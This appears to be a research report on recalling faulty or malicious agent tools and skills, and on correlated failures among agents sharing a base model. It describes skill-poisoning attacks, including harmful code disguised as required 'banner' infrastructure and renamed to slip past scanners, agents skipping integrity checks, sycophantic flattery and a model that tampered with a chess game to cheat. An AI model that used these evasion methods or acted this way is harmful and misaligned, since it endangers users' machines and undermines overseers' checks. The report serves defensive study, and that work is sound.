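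Each library should run for many nights, because a lesson rejected at the first review can come up again with more support, and using an accepted lesson can produce further evidence that favours it.

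## Can a faulty tool or skill be recalled?

If a bad tool or skill passes every check, its maintainers can still try to recall it by withdrawing it after agents have started to use it. If removing the faulty item ends the failure, an open library can tolerate some bad entries. But an agent that has read a bad skill may already have written a similar one, and deleting the original does not remove the new one.

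A complete recall has four parts:

- stop more agents from getting the item;
- disable it wherever someone has installed it;
- find and fix whatever agents derived from it;
- reverse its effects where that is still possible.

### Recalling a tool with an update

How hard it is to recall a faulty tool depends partly on where the tool runs. The first servers for the Model Context Protocol ran on the user's machine. Remote servers, which many applications can share, came later. The operator of a remote server can repair a fault once for everybody, but a program on users' machines stays faulty until each user replaces it.

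The program mcp-remote is an example of the second kind. It runs on the user's machine and lets applications that only support local servers connect to remote ones. JFrog's *Critical RCE Vulnerability in mcp-remote* (2025) disclosed a flaw, CVE-2025-6514, that let a malicious server run programs on the user's computer. JFrog's security researchers rated its severity at 9.6 out of 10. The flaw affected versions 0.0.5 to 0.1.15, and the maintainer fixed it in version 0.1.16.

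According to Docker's *MCP Horror Stories*, users had downloaded mcp-remote more than 437,000 times, though one computer can account for many downloads. The official record, MITRE's *OS command injection in mcp-remote when connecting to untrusted MCP servers* (2025), lists no exploitation as of 9 July 2025. But JFrog published its findings that day, so attackers had had little time to use them.

This recall was easy to define because the faulty item had a name, a range of bad versions and a safe replacement. It could work only if users installed the update, and the download count doesn't show how many did.

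### Recalling a skill from a marketplace

Skills are harder to recall because many people publish them and users receive them as files. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited 98,380 skills from two community registries in January 2026. These registries search public code repositories and list the skills they find, without vetting them. An installed skill runs on the user's machine with all the user's permissions.

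The team first searched the skills for suspicious patterns, which left 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something that needed further review. Two researchers examined those and confirmed that 157, or 0.16% of the original collection, were deliberately malicious.

The true number is higher. The team re-examined 413 unconfirmed candidates and found that 1.9% were attacks their test had missed. If that sample is typical, the collection contained about 80 more. In 93.2% of the sample, the code never activated during the 60 seconds, and some of it could also be malicious.

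The 157 malicious skills had gone undetected for about three months. After the researchers reported them, the registries removed or de-indexed them all. This recall was only partly successful, because de-indexing a skill makes it harder to find but doesn't delete it from its repository or from the computers of people who have installed it. Liu and colleagues also found that no agent vendor had a central registry covering every skill in use, so no vendor could have notified all the affected users.

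A single publisher was responsible for 85 of the 157 malicious skills. Each of the 85 impersonated a different brand, but they all contained the same 26 lines. This made them easier to remove, because a registry could find them all by searching for that text.

Later studies suggest that the problem has grown, and that some registries are much worse affected than the two in the audit:

- *MalSkills* (2026), from March, describes 400 confirmed malicious skills across seven registries. Of these, 262 were in three registries that already had security mechanisms.
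- *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026), from May, reports 76 confirmed cases on a registry called ClawHub. Attackers republished the same skill under new identifiers or author names, which defeats a recall by name.
- *MalSkillBench* (2026), from June, covers 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, most of them from a few large campaigns. In 86.3% of cases, the skill told the user or agent to install another program first. Deleting such a skill would leave that program on the computer.
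- *SKILLLITE* (2026), from September, cites a Cisco figure of more than 800 malicious skills planted on ClawHub, roughly 20% of the registry.

The studies used different methods and their counts probably overlap, so the counts don't give a growth rate. They do show that a registry can actively remove malicious skills and still have many left.

### Who can order a recall

Who can recall a faulty tool or skill depends on who runs the agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings in their August 2026 framework for the Australian government. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations share an environment and agree on rules, but none of them can act alone on the whole system. In open environments, agents use public infrastructure with no central authority.

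The framework's main point is that the available controls, and the people who can use them, change from one setting to the next. For a recall, the division of work would look roughly like this:

| Setting | Who can withdraw the item | Who can disable installed copies | Who can find derived copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | The operator | The operator | The operator, if it kept records |
| Federated | The host of the shared library | Each member, for its own agents | Each member, if the rules require records |
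| Open | Each registry and repository host, separately | Each user | Nobody for the system as a whole |

Suppose a company publishes a skill that runs data jobs without the integrity check, and agents at 50 other organisations install it. The company can correct its own fleet and publish a new version, but it can only ask the other organisations to update unless they gave it the authority in advance to require this. If 45 of them act on the notice within a day, the other five keep running the faulty skill, and any agent there that shares its work can reintroduce the fault.

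An agreement that names an incident coordinator in advance could also state who may issue a recall, how quickly members must comply and how they prove they have complied.

### A copy with another name

So far the item to recall has been the one that somebody published. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, show how an agent can create another. This team, from Queen's University in Canada, is not the Tencent team behind the epidemic model. They studied coding agents that save the tools they write, and found that an agent may use a bad skill as a template for a new one. The sequence is as follows:

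1. An attacker publishes a few skills that look like ordinary programming helpers but contain harmful code.
2. An agent with a new task searches the library, and one of these skills appears among the results.
3. The agent never runs the attacker's skill. It reads the code and writes its own tool in the same style, harmful part included.
4. It runs the new tool and saves it to the library under a name of its own choosing.
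5. Other tasks retrieve the saved copy, and the process can begin again.

The researchers call this self-poisoning. Their attack makes it more likely by surrounding the harmful code with a "banner", ordinary-looking programming elements that present the code as required infrastructure. In the tests, the harmful code could reach only fake credentials and a server on the same machine.

They tested six models on 153 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, choosing tasks that involve programming tools. The library held 232 harmless skills and eight planted ones, and each search returned the five closest matches. The main measure was the share of tasks in which the agent added a new malicious skill to the library. It is the product of two rates:

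$$\text{share poisoned} = \Pr(\text{planted skill retrieved}) \times \Pr(\text{agent copies it} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

The first rate was 78.4% for all six models because they used the same search. The second ranged from 25.9% to 53.3%, so agents poisoned the library in 20.3% to 41.8% of tasks. The original eight malicious skills led to between 31 and 64 new ones, and the harmful code ran in nearly every case.

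An ordinary fault would have no banner to help it spread. Without the banner, the most susceptible model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, still copied the harmful code in 11.1% of tasks. In a control test, it copied elements of harmless helper code in 13.7% of tasks, so it doesn't seem to have avoided the harmful code because it was harmful. Four of the other models copied harmless elements in only 0.7% to 4.6% of tasks. Faults may therefore spread much less among agents that use those models, but Wu and colleagues report the test without a banner only for DeepSeek.

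The attack also worked under other conditions. A single planted skill poisoned 19.6% of tasks with DeepSeek. When the researchers rewrote the planted skills' descriptions to suit one type of task, the highest rate rose to 86.7%, or 13 of 15 tasks. Across all 500 benchmark tasks, including those less related to the planted skills, the DeepSeek rate was 25.8%.

However, the set-up encouraged copying. The researchers asked the agent to write a reusable tool for every task and let it read existing skills but not run them. Agents that mostly reuse what is in the library would write fewer copies. The experiment also excluded tools that agents only call and skills that consist of written instructions, which together make up much of what the marketplaces offer.

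### Five rounds after the planted skills were gone

To test a recall, the researchers removed all eight planted skills after the first round and let the agents continue for five more. At the end of each round, they replaced a random half of the library with skills the agents had just written.

| Model | Tasks poisoned in the main test | Rate in round 5, compared with the first round |
|---|---|---|
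| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.6% | 197% |
| Gemma 4 | 23.5% | 119% |
| Devstral Small 2 | 37.3% | 92% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 50% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.3% | 3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.8% | 2% |

Three of the six models stayed infected. With Qwen, the share of poisoned tasks rose to 68%, even though the library no longer contained anything the attacker had published. With Gemma, the share reached 29.4%, and with Devstral it barely changed.

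Removing the eight original items did so little for Qwen because many more malicious skills, which it had written itself, stayed in the library. Qwen wrote about 53 malicious skills in the first round, and about 91% of new skills entered the library. By a rough calculation, the recall left about 48 bad entries, a fifth of the library.

DeepSeek copied most readily, yet its infection almost disappeared because it wrote tools for particular problems. In 765 later tasks with each model, the search never returned an infected copy from DeepSeek or from MiniMax, which also wrote problem-specific tools. Qwen and Gemma tended to write general-purpose helpers that matched many later tasks.

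Wu and colleagues express this as an average number of new infected skills per existing one:

$$\rho = c \cdot q \cdot \phi$$

Here $c$ is the chance that the agent copies an infected skill it retrieves, $q$ is the number of tasks per round that retrieve that skill, and $\phi$ is the chance that a new skill enters the library. As in the epidemic model, the infection should grow only if $\rho$ is above 1.

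The formula shows why both copying and retrieval matter, but it predicted the outcomes badly. For Qwen, the measured values give $0.442 \times 18.25 \times 0.910 \approx 7.3$. The estimates for the other models ranged from 1.3 to 6.6, so the infection should have grown in all six cases, but it grew in only two. The researchers had measured $q$ by placing one infected skill at a time in the original library, but in the actual experiment, infected skills competed for places in the search results with one another and with everything else the agents had written. An operator therefore can't use this estimate to decide whether a simple recall is enough.

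The results also depend on how the library changes. Replacing half of it each round quickly removes curated entries and makes room for copies. In a separate test with DeepSeek, where the planted skills stayed in place, the infection did not grow when the researchers replaced a quarter of the library each round. It levelled off at about 53% of tasks when they replaced half, and with three-quarters replaced it had reached 60.1% and was still rising. They did not vary the replacement rate in the recall test, so a library that keeps its old skills and adds new ones slowly might recover where this one did not, or it might keep its infected copies for longer.

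### Why scanners miss the copies

A recall could still work if software could recognise the copies. The researchers tried four common detectors on the planted skills and on the agents' copies.

| Detector | Planted skills caught | False alarms on harmless library skills | Copies caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known bad names | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Code scanner | 100% | 8% | 85% |
| Code scanner, after a one-line change to the attack | 25% | 8% | 7% |
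| Safety classifier | 25% | 1% | 2% |
| Detector for injected instructions | 100% | 47% | 11% |

The name list covered all the planted skills and their helper functions, but it caught none of the 275 copies from the six models because the agents had chosen new names. The code scanner did well only while the attack used one recognisable command.

Another filter searched each new skill for the attack's characteristic code just before the agent saved it. No infected skill that matched the pattern entered the library, but the harmful code still ran in 49 of the 153 tasks, because the agent used its new tool before trying to save it. A filter at that point can stop the attack from spreading, but it can't prevent the first harm. Renaming part of the attack also got it past the filter.

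Scanners have even less evidence to work with when a skill's only fault is a missing integrity check. In the audit of marketplace skills, the researchers watched what each skill did, which suggests a better kind of test. An operator could run every data-processing skill on a corrupted file and recall any that don't stop.

### A warning before the agent writes

The simplest defence Wu and colleagues propose is a short system prompt warning the agent that parts of retrieved code may be falsely labelled as required, and telling it to copy such parts only if the task needs them. In the main test, this reduced the share of poisoned tasks to 1.8% or less for every model. The highest share in any test was 6.7%, or one task in a group of 15. Agents completed about as many tasks as before.

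The warning has to be specific. Two vaguer versions that advised caution but did not tell the agent to refuse the suspicious parts left the rate at about 30%. The full warning kept the rate at 1.3% or less across several disguised versions of the attack. The researchers did not test an attacker who had read the exact warning and designed a banner to defeat it.

It is less clear whether the warning would help with accidents. It reduced DeepSeek's copying of harmless helper code from 13.7% to 2.0% of tasks, so it might also reduce the copying of faulty code that has no banner. But the warning is also an instruction to write only what the task needs, so an agent could treat an integrity check as unnecessary and leave it out, even when the skill it retrieved was sound.

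### Signed quarantine

The second proposal, which doesn't rely on the agent's judgement, divides the library into two levels. Agents can retrieve skills only from the first level, where a curator has approved each entry with a digital signature and logged it. Everything that agents write goes into the second level, a quarantine that searches don't cover.

A copy of a bad skill then cannot influence later tasks. Wu and colleagues prove that an agent has a negligible chance of retrieving such a copy, provided that agents cannot forge signatures or get the curator to approve their work, and that quarantined text doesn't reach them by another route, such as an error message or a summary of past work. The proof applies to an idealised system, and they did not test it in an experiment.

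The gate also makes an ordinary recall effective again. If the curator approves a bad skill by mistake, agents may copy it on many tasks, but every copy stays in quarantine. Once the curator withdraws the original, no active copy remains in the library. Signing doesn't prevent the initial harm, though, since agents can run the faulty tools they have just written.

Requiring review means agents cannot build on their own experience until somebody has checked it, which removes much of the benefit of self-evolving agents. In a fleet of 1,000 agents that each write one skill a day, spending five minutes reviewing each skill would take about 83 hours every day. The operator could hire about ten full-time reviewers, automate part of the review or let most skills wait.

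Once the curator starts to approve agents' skills, the guarantee depends on how many bad ones get through. Suppose each infected skill would lead to $\rho$ new ones without review, and the curator mistakenly approves a fraction $m$ of them. The infection dies out if

$$m\rho < 1$$

If each infected skill would otherwise lead to three more, the curator has to catch over two-thirds of them to stop the spread. That seems achievable for code that sends passwords to a stranger, but less so for a skill with a missing check, which could look fine to every reviewer.

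### Finding and repairing what agents derived

A library without signed quarantine needs a way to find copies of a skill after recalling it. The most direct method is to record which skills each agent had read when it wrote a new one. If a skill proves faulty, the operator can then quarantine everything that agents wrote after reading it. Tracing live tasks, by contrast, can stop an agent from acting but leaves its saved skills in place.

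In the main *EVOMAL* test, agents had a planted skill among their search results in about 120 of the 153 tasks. A recall based on these records would have caught all 64 of DeepSeek's malicious skills, along with up to 56 clean ones. With GPT-OSS it would have caught 31 malicious skills and up to 89 clean ones. A later recall catches more clean skills, because once infected skills appear in nearly every search, a recall by descent covers nearly everything written since.

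The operator would then have to sort the quarantined skills. Deleting them all is safe but throws away useful work. Repairing them means removing the harmful part or restoring a missing step, then testing each skill again. A repair can also fail later, as some of Wang and colleagues' memory repairs did.

Chen and colleagues conclude in their October 2026 survey of self-evolving agents that there is still little evidence on repairing such descendants or on what happens when agents resume learning afterwards. They point out that a recovery needs more proof than an attack, because one successful path is enough to show that an attack works, while researchers testing a recovery have to check every relevant place where the fault could become active again.

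By that standard, *EVOMAL* is good evidence that deleting the published item can fail. It is much weaker evidence about how often recalls would fail in practice, because it covers only one way of replacing skills and an attack designed to encourage copying. It also doesn't show that a more thorough recall would fail, because the five-round test removed only the planted skills and left every copy in place.

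### A recall test that would count

A useful test would compare several kinds of recall and continue long enough for a surviving copy to spread again. It could work like this:

1. Researchers set up many identical libraries and let agents use them for ordinary work. In some, they place a harmful but inert skill with a banner. In others, they place one without a banner, or a data-processing skill that lacks a required check. The rest serve as controls and receive no faulty skill.
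2. They wait for one, five or 20 rounds before they announce the fault, since copies may accumulate with every round of delay.
3. They recall the faulty skill in different ways. In one group they delete only the named item. In another they also delete skills with similar text, in a third they quarantine everything written after an agent read the item, and in a fourth they repair and retest those skills.
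4. The agents resume learning for at least 20 more rounds, and the researchers count harmful actions, surviving copies, lost good skills and completed tasks.

The control libraries matter because agents can reach the same bad idea independently, as may have happened when OpenAI's agents rebuilt their message board after its deletion. If agents in the control libraries also start to skip integrity checks, recalling every copy would not end the problem. A recall should count as successful when harm in the library where it was carried out falls to the level in the controls and stays there.

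The researchers should repeat the test with both libraries that grow and libraries that replace old skills, and with agents that can either reuse a skill or write a new one. To show with 95% confidence that a recall method fails in fewer than 5% of libraries, they would need to test about 60 libraries and find no failures.

Some of the libraries should belong to different organisations. One organisation would discover the fault and send a notice, and the others would have to find their own copies using only that notice and their own records. If deleting the named item restored most libraries to the level of the controls, marketplaces could manage with fast takedowns and good notices. If only a recall by descent succeeded, every organisation that lets agents write skills would need to record what those agents read, starting before the first fault appears.

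## Does a common base model make separate agents fail together?

Agents that run on the same base model can make the same mistake without copying it from each other, so an investigator can't trace it back to a source agent as they could with a copied skill. Suppose all 1,000 agents in the fleet have private memory stores, and 100 of them process files with out-of-date fingerprints. If the model tends to skip any check that blocks its work, most of those 100 agents may skip the fingerprint check without having read about the shortcut in another agent's notes.

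Supporters of isolation assume that agents kept apart will also fail apart. A common model can make that assumption false by three routes:

- **An inherited weakness.** Every agent has had the same blind spot since the developer trained the model.
- **A faulty update.** The developer changes the model, or the software that runs it, and the change reaches every agent that uses it.
- **Training on agents' output.** An operator trains the next version of the model on records of its agents' work, so one agent's habit can enter the weights that all of them use.

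Only training on agents' output carries anything from one agent to another.

### Five checkers with one blind spot

Suppose an operator has five agents review every data job for a skipped integrity check, and each agent misses 10% of skipped checks. If their misses are independent, all five miss the same skipped check with probability $0.1^5$, or 1 in 100,000.

Now suppose that 30% of each checker's misses have a shared cause, such as a tendency of the base model to treat a finished job as a correct one. In 3% of cases (30% of 10%), that tendency makes all five miss the fault. The total is

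$$0.03 + 0.97 \times \left(\frac{0.07}{0.97}\right)^5 \approx 0.03$$

or about 3 in 100, which is 3,000 times the independent figure. The second term is the chance that all five miss the fault for separate reasons, and it adds only about two in a million.

Adding checkers beyond two hardly helps. Two checkers would both miss the fault 3.5% of the time, and five or even 50 would all miss it 3.0% of the time. Testing one checker at a time would not expose the problem, because each misses 10% of faults whether or not the misses coincide.

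An operator can measure how often two checkers miss the same faults by planting 1,000 faults and having both checkers examine each one. Independent checkers would both miss about 10, while checkers that share 30% of their misses would both miss about 35. But the count doesn't show why both checkers missed a fault. Some faults are hard for any checker to see, and replacing one of the models would not help with those.

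### When a better algorithm gives worse results

Economists and computer scientists call dependence on a common algorithm "monoculture", after the farming practice that exposes a whole crop to one disease. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unexpected happens.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm available to both. The firms then choose in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate who remains. The algorithm is more accurate than either evaluator, but if both firms use it, they get the same ranking.

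For example, suppose one of three candidates is good and the other two are useless. An evaluator ranks the good candidate first 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. When either fails to rank the good candidate first, that candidate is equally likely to come second or third, and the other two are in random order.

If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the good candidate whenever she is in the top two places, which happens in 80% of cases. If both use their own evaluators, the first firm hires her 50% of the time. When it doesn't, the second firm prefers her to the other remaining candidate 62.5% of the time. Together they hire her in

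$$0.50 + 0.50 \times 0.625 = 81.25\%$$

of cases. The less accurate evaluators do slightly better as a pair because the second firm gets a fresh judgement, not the next name on a ranking that has already proved wrong. Yet neither firm has a reason to give up the algorithm. Against a competitor that uses it, a firm hires the good candidate 40% of the time with the algorithm and 37.5% of the time with its own evaluator.

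Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this trap can occur at any level of human accuracy if two conditions hold. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, each ranking's top candidate must be better, on average, than its second. Second, the firm that chooses later must do better, on average, when its competitor used a less accurate ranking.

The theorem depends on the firms competing for the same candidates. Agents that process separate files don't compete, so they would still make fewer errors on average with a more accurate common model. The result is more relevant to second opinions, where an independent judgement can be more useful than a repeat of a more accurate one.

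Bommasani and colleagues (2022) studied how monoculture affects applicants. They proposed that systems built from the same components are more likely to produce correlated outputs, so every employer might reject the same person, according to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). The equivalent in a fleet of agents would be a type of corrupted file that every agent lets through.

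Other researchers think the danger is overstated. In the comparisons in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), a common system that combined several algorithms did best, separate algorithms came close behind, and a single common algorithm did worst. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that the risk there is not grave. These are good reasons to doubt that sharing always lowers average quality. But a system that combines several algorithms keeps their diversity, so it doesn't help a fleet that runs on a single model.

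### How often different models make the same mistake

Kim and colleagues tested whether models from different developers make different errors. Using multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, they counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong.

| | Hugging Face leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
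| Same wrong answer when both were wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Rate expected by chance | 12.7% | 33.3% |

The chance rate is lower for Hugging Face because most of its questions offer ten choices, while those on Helm offer four. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than expected by chance.

A shared developer explained little of this. After allowing for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed 2.2 percentage points more often on Helm. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture another 7.6. Accuracy mattered more on Helm, where two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than an average pair. Operators who buy the best model from each of several vendors may therefore get less variety than they expect.

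In one case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

The chance rates make the problem look somewhat worse than it is, because they treat all wrong answers as equally likely. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) argues that researchers should compare a pair's agreement with how often other models give each wrong answer. If nearly all models give the same wrong answer, agreement between two of them is weak evidence of a special connection. Such agreement is still a problem for an operator who wants one model to catch the other's mistakes.

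In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model scored 90.5%, higher than the vote, because weaker models outvoted it by choosing the same wrong answer.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly. If each model had independently failed 80% of the questions, the expected number would be about three. A few of the 160 may have had wrong answer keys, so correct answers to them would have been marked wrong.

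These figures cannot replace the 30% in the example of the five checkers. They measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas the example depends on how often both are wrong. Checkers that miss a skipped integrity check can be wrong in only one way, so they always give the same wrong answer. The tests also used exam questions and did not observe agents at work.

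Kim and colleagues found that when one model judged other models' answers, it overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it would have given the same one. The overestimate was often larger for models from the same company as the judge. SkillClaw's trial used one model throughout, so it was exposed to the same bias.

### A faulty update that users liked

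In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

- **Thursday 24 April:** the rollout began, and OpenAI completed it the next day.
- **Sunday 27 April:** OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving and changed its standing instructions late that night to limit the harm.
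- **Monday 28 April:** it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The fault therefore lasted about five days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, though some may not have used this model. The fault reached users without any other user or agent having to pass it on.

The update had been through most of the checks that supporters of staged release recommend. OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version first seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI released it because of the other results. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured flattery.

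The cause resembles the integrity-check shortcut. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. People often approve of agreeable answers, so both the ratings-based reward and the trial favoured flattery. A larger trial of the same kind would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion, with more confidence.

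A model can also fail without any change to its weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs in the systems that run its Claude models. One bug sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests when it began on 5 August 2025, and 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

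The damage varied widely between agents on the same model. On Amazon's platform the routing bug never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests, and on Google's it affected less than 0.0004%. Within Anthropic's own service, a user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. Differences between platforms limited the reach of the bugs, but they also slowed the diagnosis, because users reported different symptoms at different rates and no single cause stood out.

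Agents can also fail together because they share the software around a model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes to its agent products degraded their work in March and April 2026. One was a bug that discarded an agent's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour. Another was an instruction to write shorter replies, which made three different models worse at coding. Switching between those models would not have helped, but customers who called the same models directly through Anthropic's API were unaffected.

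The reasoning bug had passed human reviews, automated reviews and several layers of tests. Anthropic later repeated the automated review with two of its models. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is only one bug, and Opus 4.7 is the newer, stronger model, so the result is better evidence for using a stronger checker than for using an independent one.

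These cases are good evidence that a fault at a developer can reach many users quickly. They are weaker evidence about fleets of agents, because OpenAI's update changed a chat product. An operator whose agents call a fixed version of a model would avoid that kind of update, but not a bug in the servers that run the model.

### A preference hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. They called the effect subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the basic experiment:

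1. Researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats, then ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
2. They discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They train a "student" model on the remaining lists, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" far more often than before.

The effect was strongest when teacher and student started as the same model. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives a short account of why. Let $\theta_0$ be the starting weights, and let the teacher's weights be $\theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the direction in which the preference moved them and $\varepsilon$ is how far. Training on the numbers moves the student from $\theta_0$ by a small step $\delta$. Its squared distance from the teacher then changes by

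$$\|\delta\|^2 - 2\varepsilon\,\delta^{\top}\Delta$$

If $\delta$ points even partly in the direction of $\Delta$, a small enough step makes this negative, so the student moves closer to the teacher. As it learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, it also acquires some of the teacher's preference. A student that starts from different weights may learn to produce similar numbers through a change unrelated to $\Delta$.

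*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two student models on the same million number lists, written by a Qwen model that favored cats. The student built on the same Qwen model named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The student built on a Llama model named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Each setting was run only once.

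A common starting point helps, but the effect doesn't require it. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many small student models on number lists and compared them with control students, whose teachers had no preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's, and how large the gain was in those runs.

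| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The gap was smaller when the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its probabilities for each next word. With this training method, the preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Developers increasingly use such methods, and with them a different base model gives less protection than one would expect from the table.

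Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, transferred behaviour that matters more than a harmless preference for cats. Their teacher cheated in a chess game that a model could win only by tampering with it. Students trained on the teacher's number lists, including its probabilities for each number, tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In another test, a teacher answered in French only when a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students answered in French for 23.5% of such prompts and for none of the others. A short trial could easily miss a habit with such a specific trigger.

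One of these transfers did not occur when the teacher and student had different base models. In the strongest set-up, training on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions raised a student's accuracy at counting letters from 27.3% to 59.8% when both used the same model. A student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it largely disappeared when the student's standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. They also found that it occurred only when they trained a small add-on to the weights, not the whole model. Tang and colleagues dispute this because they produced the effect while training all the weights of a small model. Dubiński and colleagues call their results an existence proof and don't claim the same thing happens in commercial training.

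Transfer is strongest when an operator trains a model on its own agents' records, because the model and the agents start from the same weights. Even if the operator deletes every record in which an agent skipped an integrity check, the remaining records could still carry the habit. The cat-loving teachers got their preference from an instruction, much as an agent could get this habit from the integrity-check note in its memory. But none of these experiments used records of ordinary agent work, so the size of the risk is unknown. A cautious operator could leave out everything written by agents that had read the note, instead of searching the text for signs of it.

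### Would a mixture of models help?

An operator could run the fleet on models from several vendors. How much that would help depends on the route.

| Route | Would separate memory stores help? | Would another vendor's model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited weakness | No | Partly, because different models often make the same errors |
| Faulty update | No | Yes, for the agents that use the other model |
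| Training on agents' output | Only if the operator also keeps the training records separate | Usually, though some traits pass between different models |

When agents inherit a weakness from their base model, a checker built on a different model can help even if its errors are not independent of theirs. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults. If two checkers on the same model share 80% of their misses, 8% of faults get past both. If two checkers on different models share 30%, only 3% do, though independent checkers would let just 1% through.

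Agents on different models can behave very differently, as the test with unsafe work histories showed, but different failure rates don't prove that the failures are independent. The safer model might fail only on tasks that the other models also fail, and then using those models as checkers would catch none of its failures.

Mixing models also has drawbacks. The operator may have to give some work to a weaker model, and a simple vote can then lower accuracy, as it did on Colombian law. Kim and colleagues found a similar trade-off in a simulated job market, where employers hired the best applicants when each used one of the latest models, even though those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly selected models. Each model also needs its own instructions and tests. Anthropic began adapting Claude Code to Opus 4.7 several weeks before the model's release, and a fleet with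 models from five vendors would need similar work for each.

More vendors also mean more faulty updates. Suppose each vendor releases one faulty update a year and takes five days to withdraw it. With a single vendor, the fault affects all 1,000 agents for five days. With five vendors and 200 agents on each, a fault affects 200 agents for five days, five times a year. The total is 5,000 agent-days either way. Using five vendors reduces the number of agents that fail at once, which matters to a hospital that has to keep working through a failure. It is a poor choice where one faulty agent can cause a disaster, because the fleet receives five faulty updates a year instead of one.

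Supporters of a common model argue that its developer can repair it everywhere at once. OpenAI's rollback, for example, restored an earlier version for everyone in about a day. Repairs can take longer, however. Anthropic began to deploy a fix for its routing bug on 4 September, but the fix did not reach every platform until 18 September. Quick repair also depends on someone recognising the fault and on having a sound version to restore. If a weakness has been in the model from the beginning, there may be no earlier version without it.

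A cheaper way to add variety is to update the fleet in stages, keeping, say, 100 agents on the previous version for several weeks as a fallback. This would help with a bad update but not with a weakness both versions share.

Some checks, such as the integrity check, don't need a language model. The integrity check shares no weights with any agent and doesn't judge the quality of finished jobs. If the operator runs it outside the agents' control and refuses results from unchecked files, it can block corrupted files even when all 1,000 agents tend to make the same mistake, as long as the recorded fingerprints are correct.
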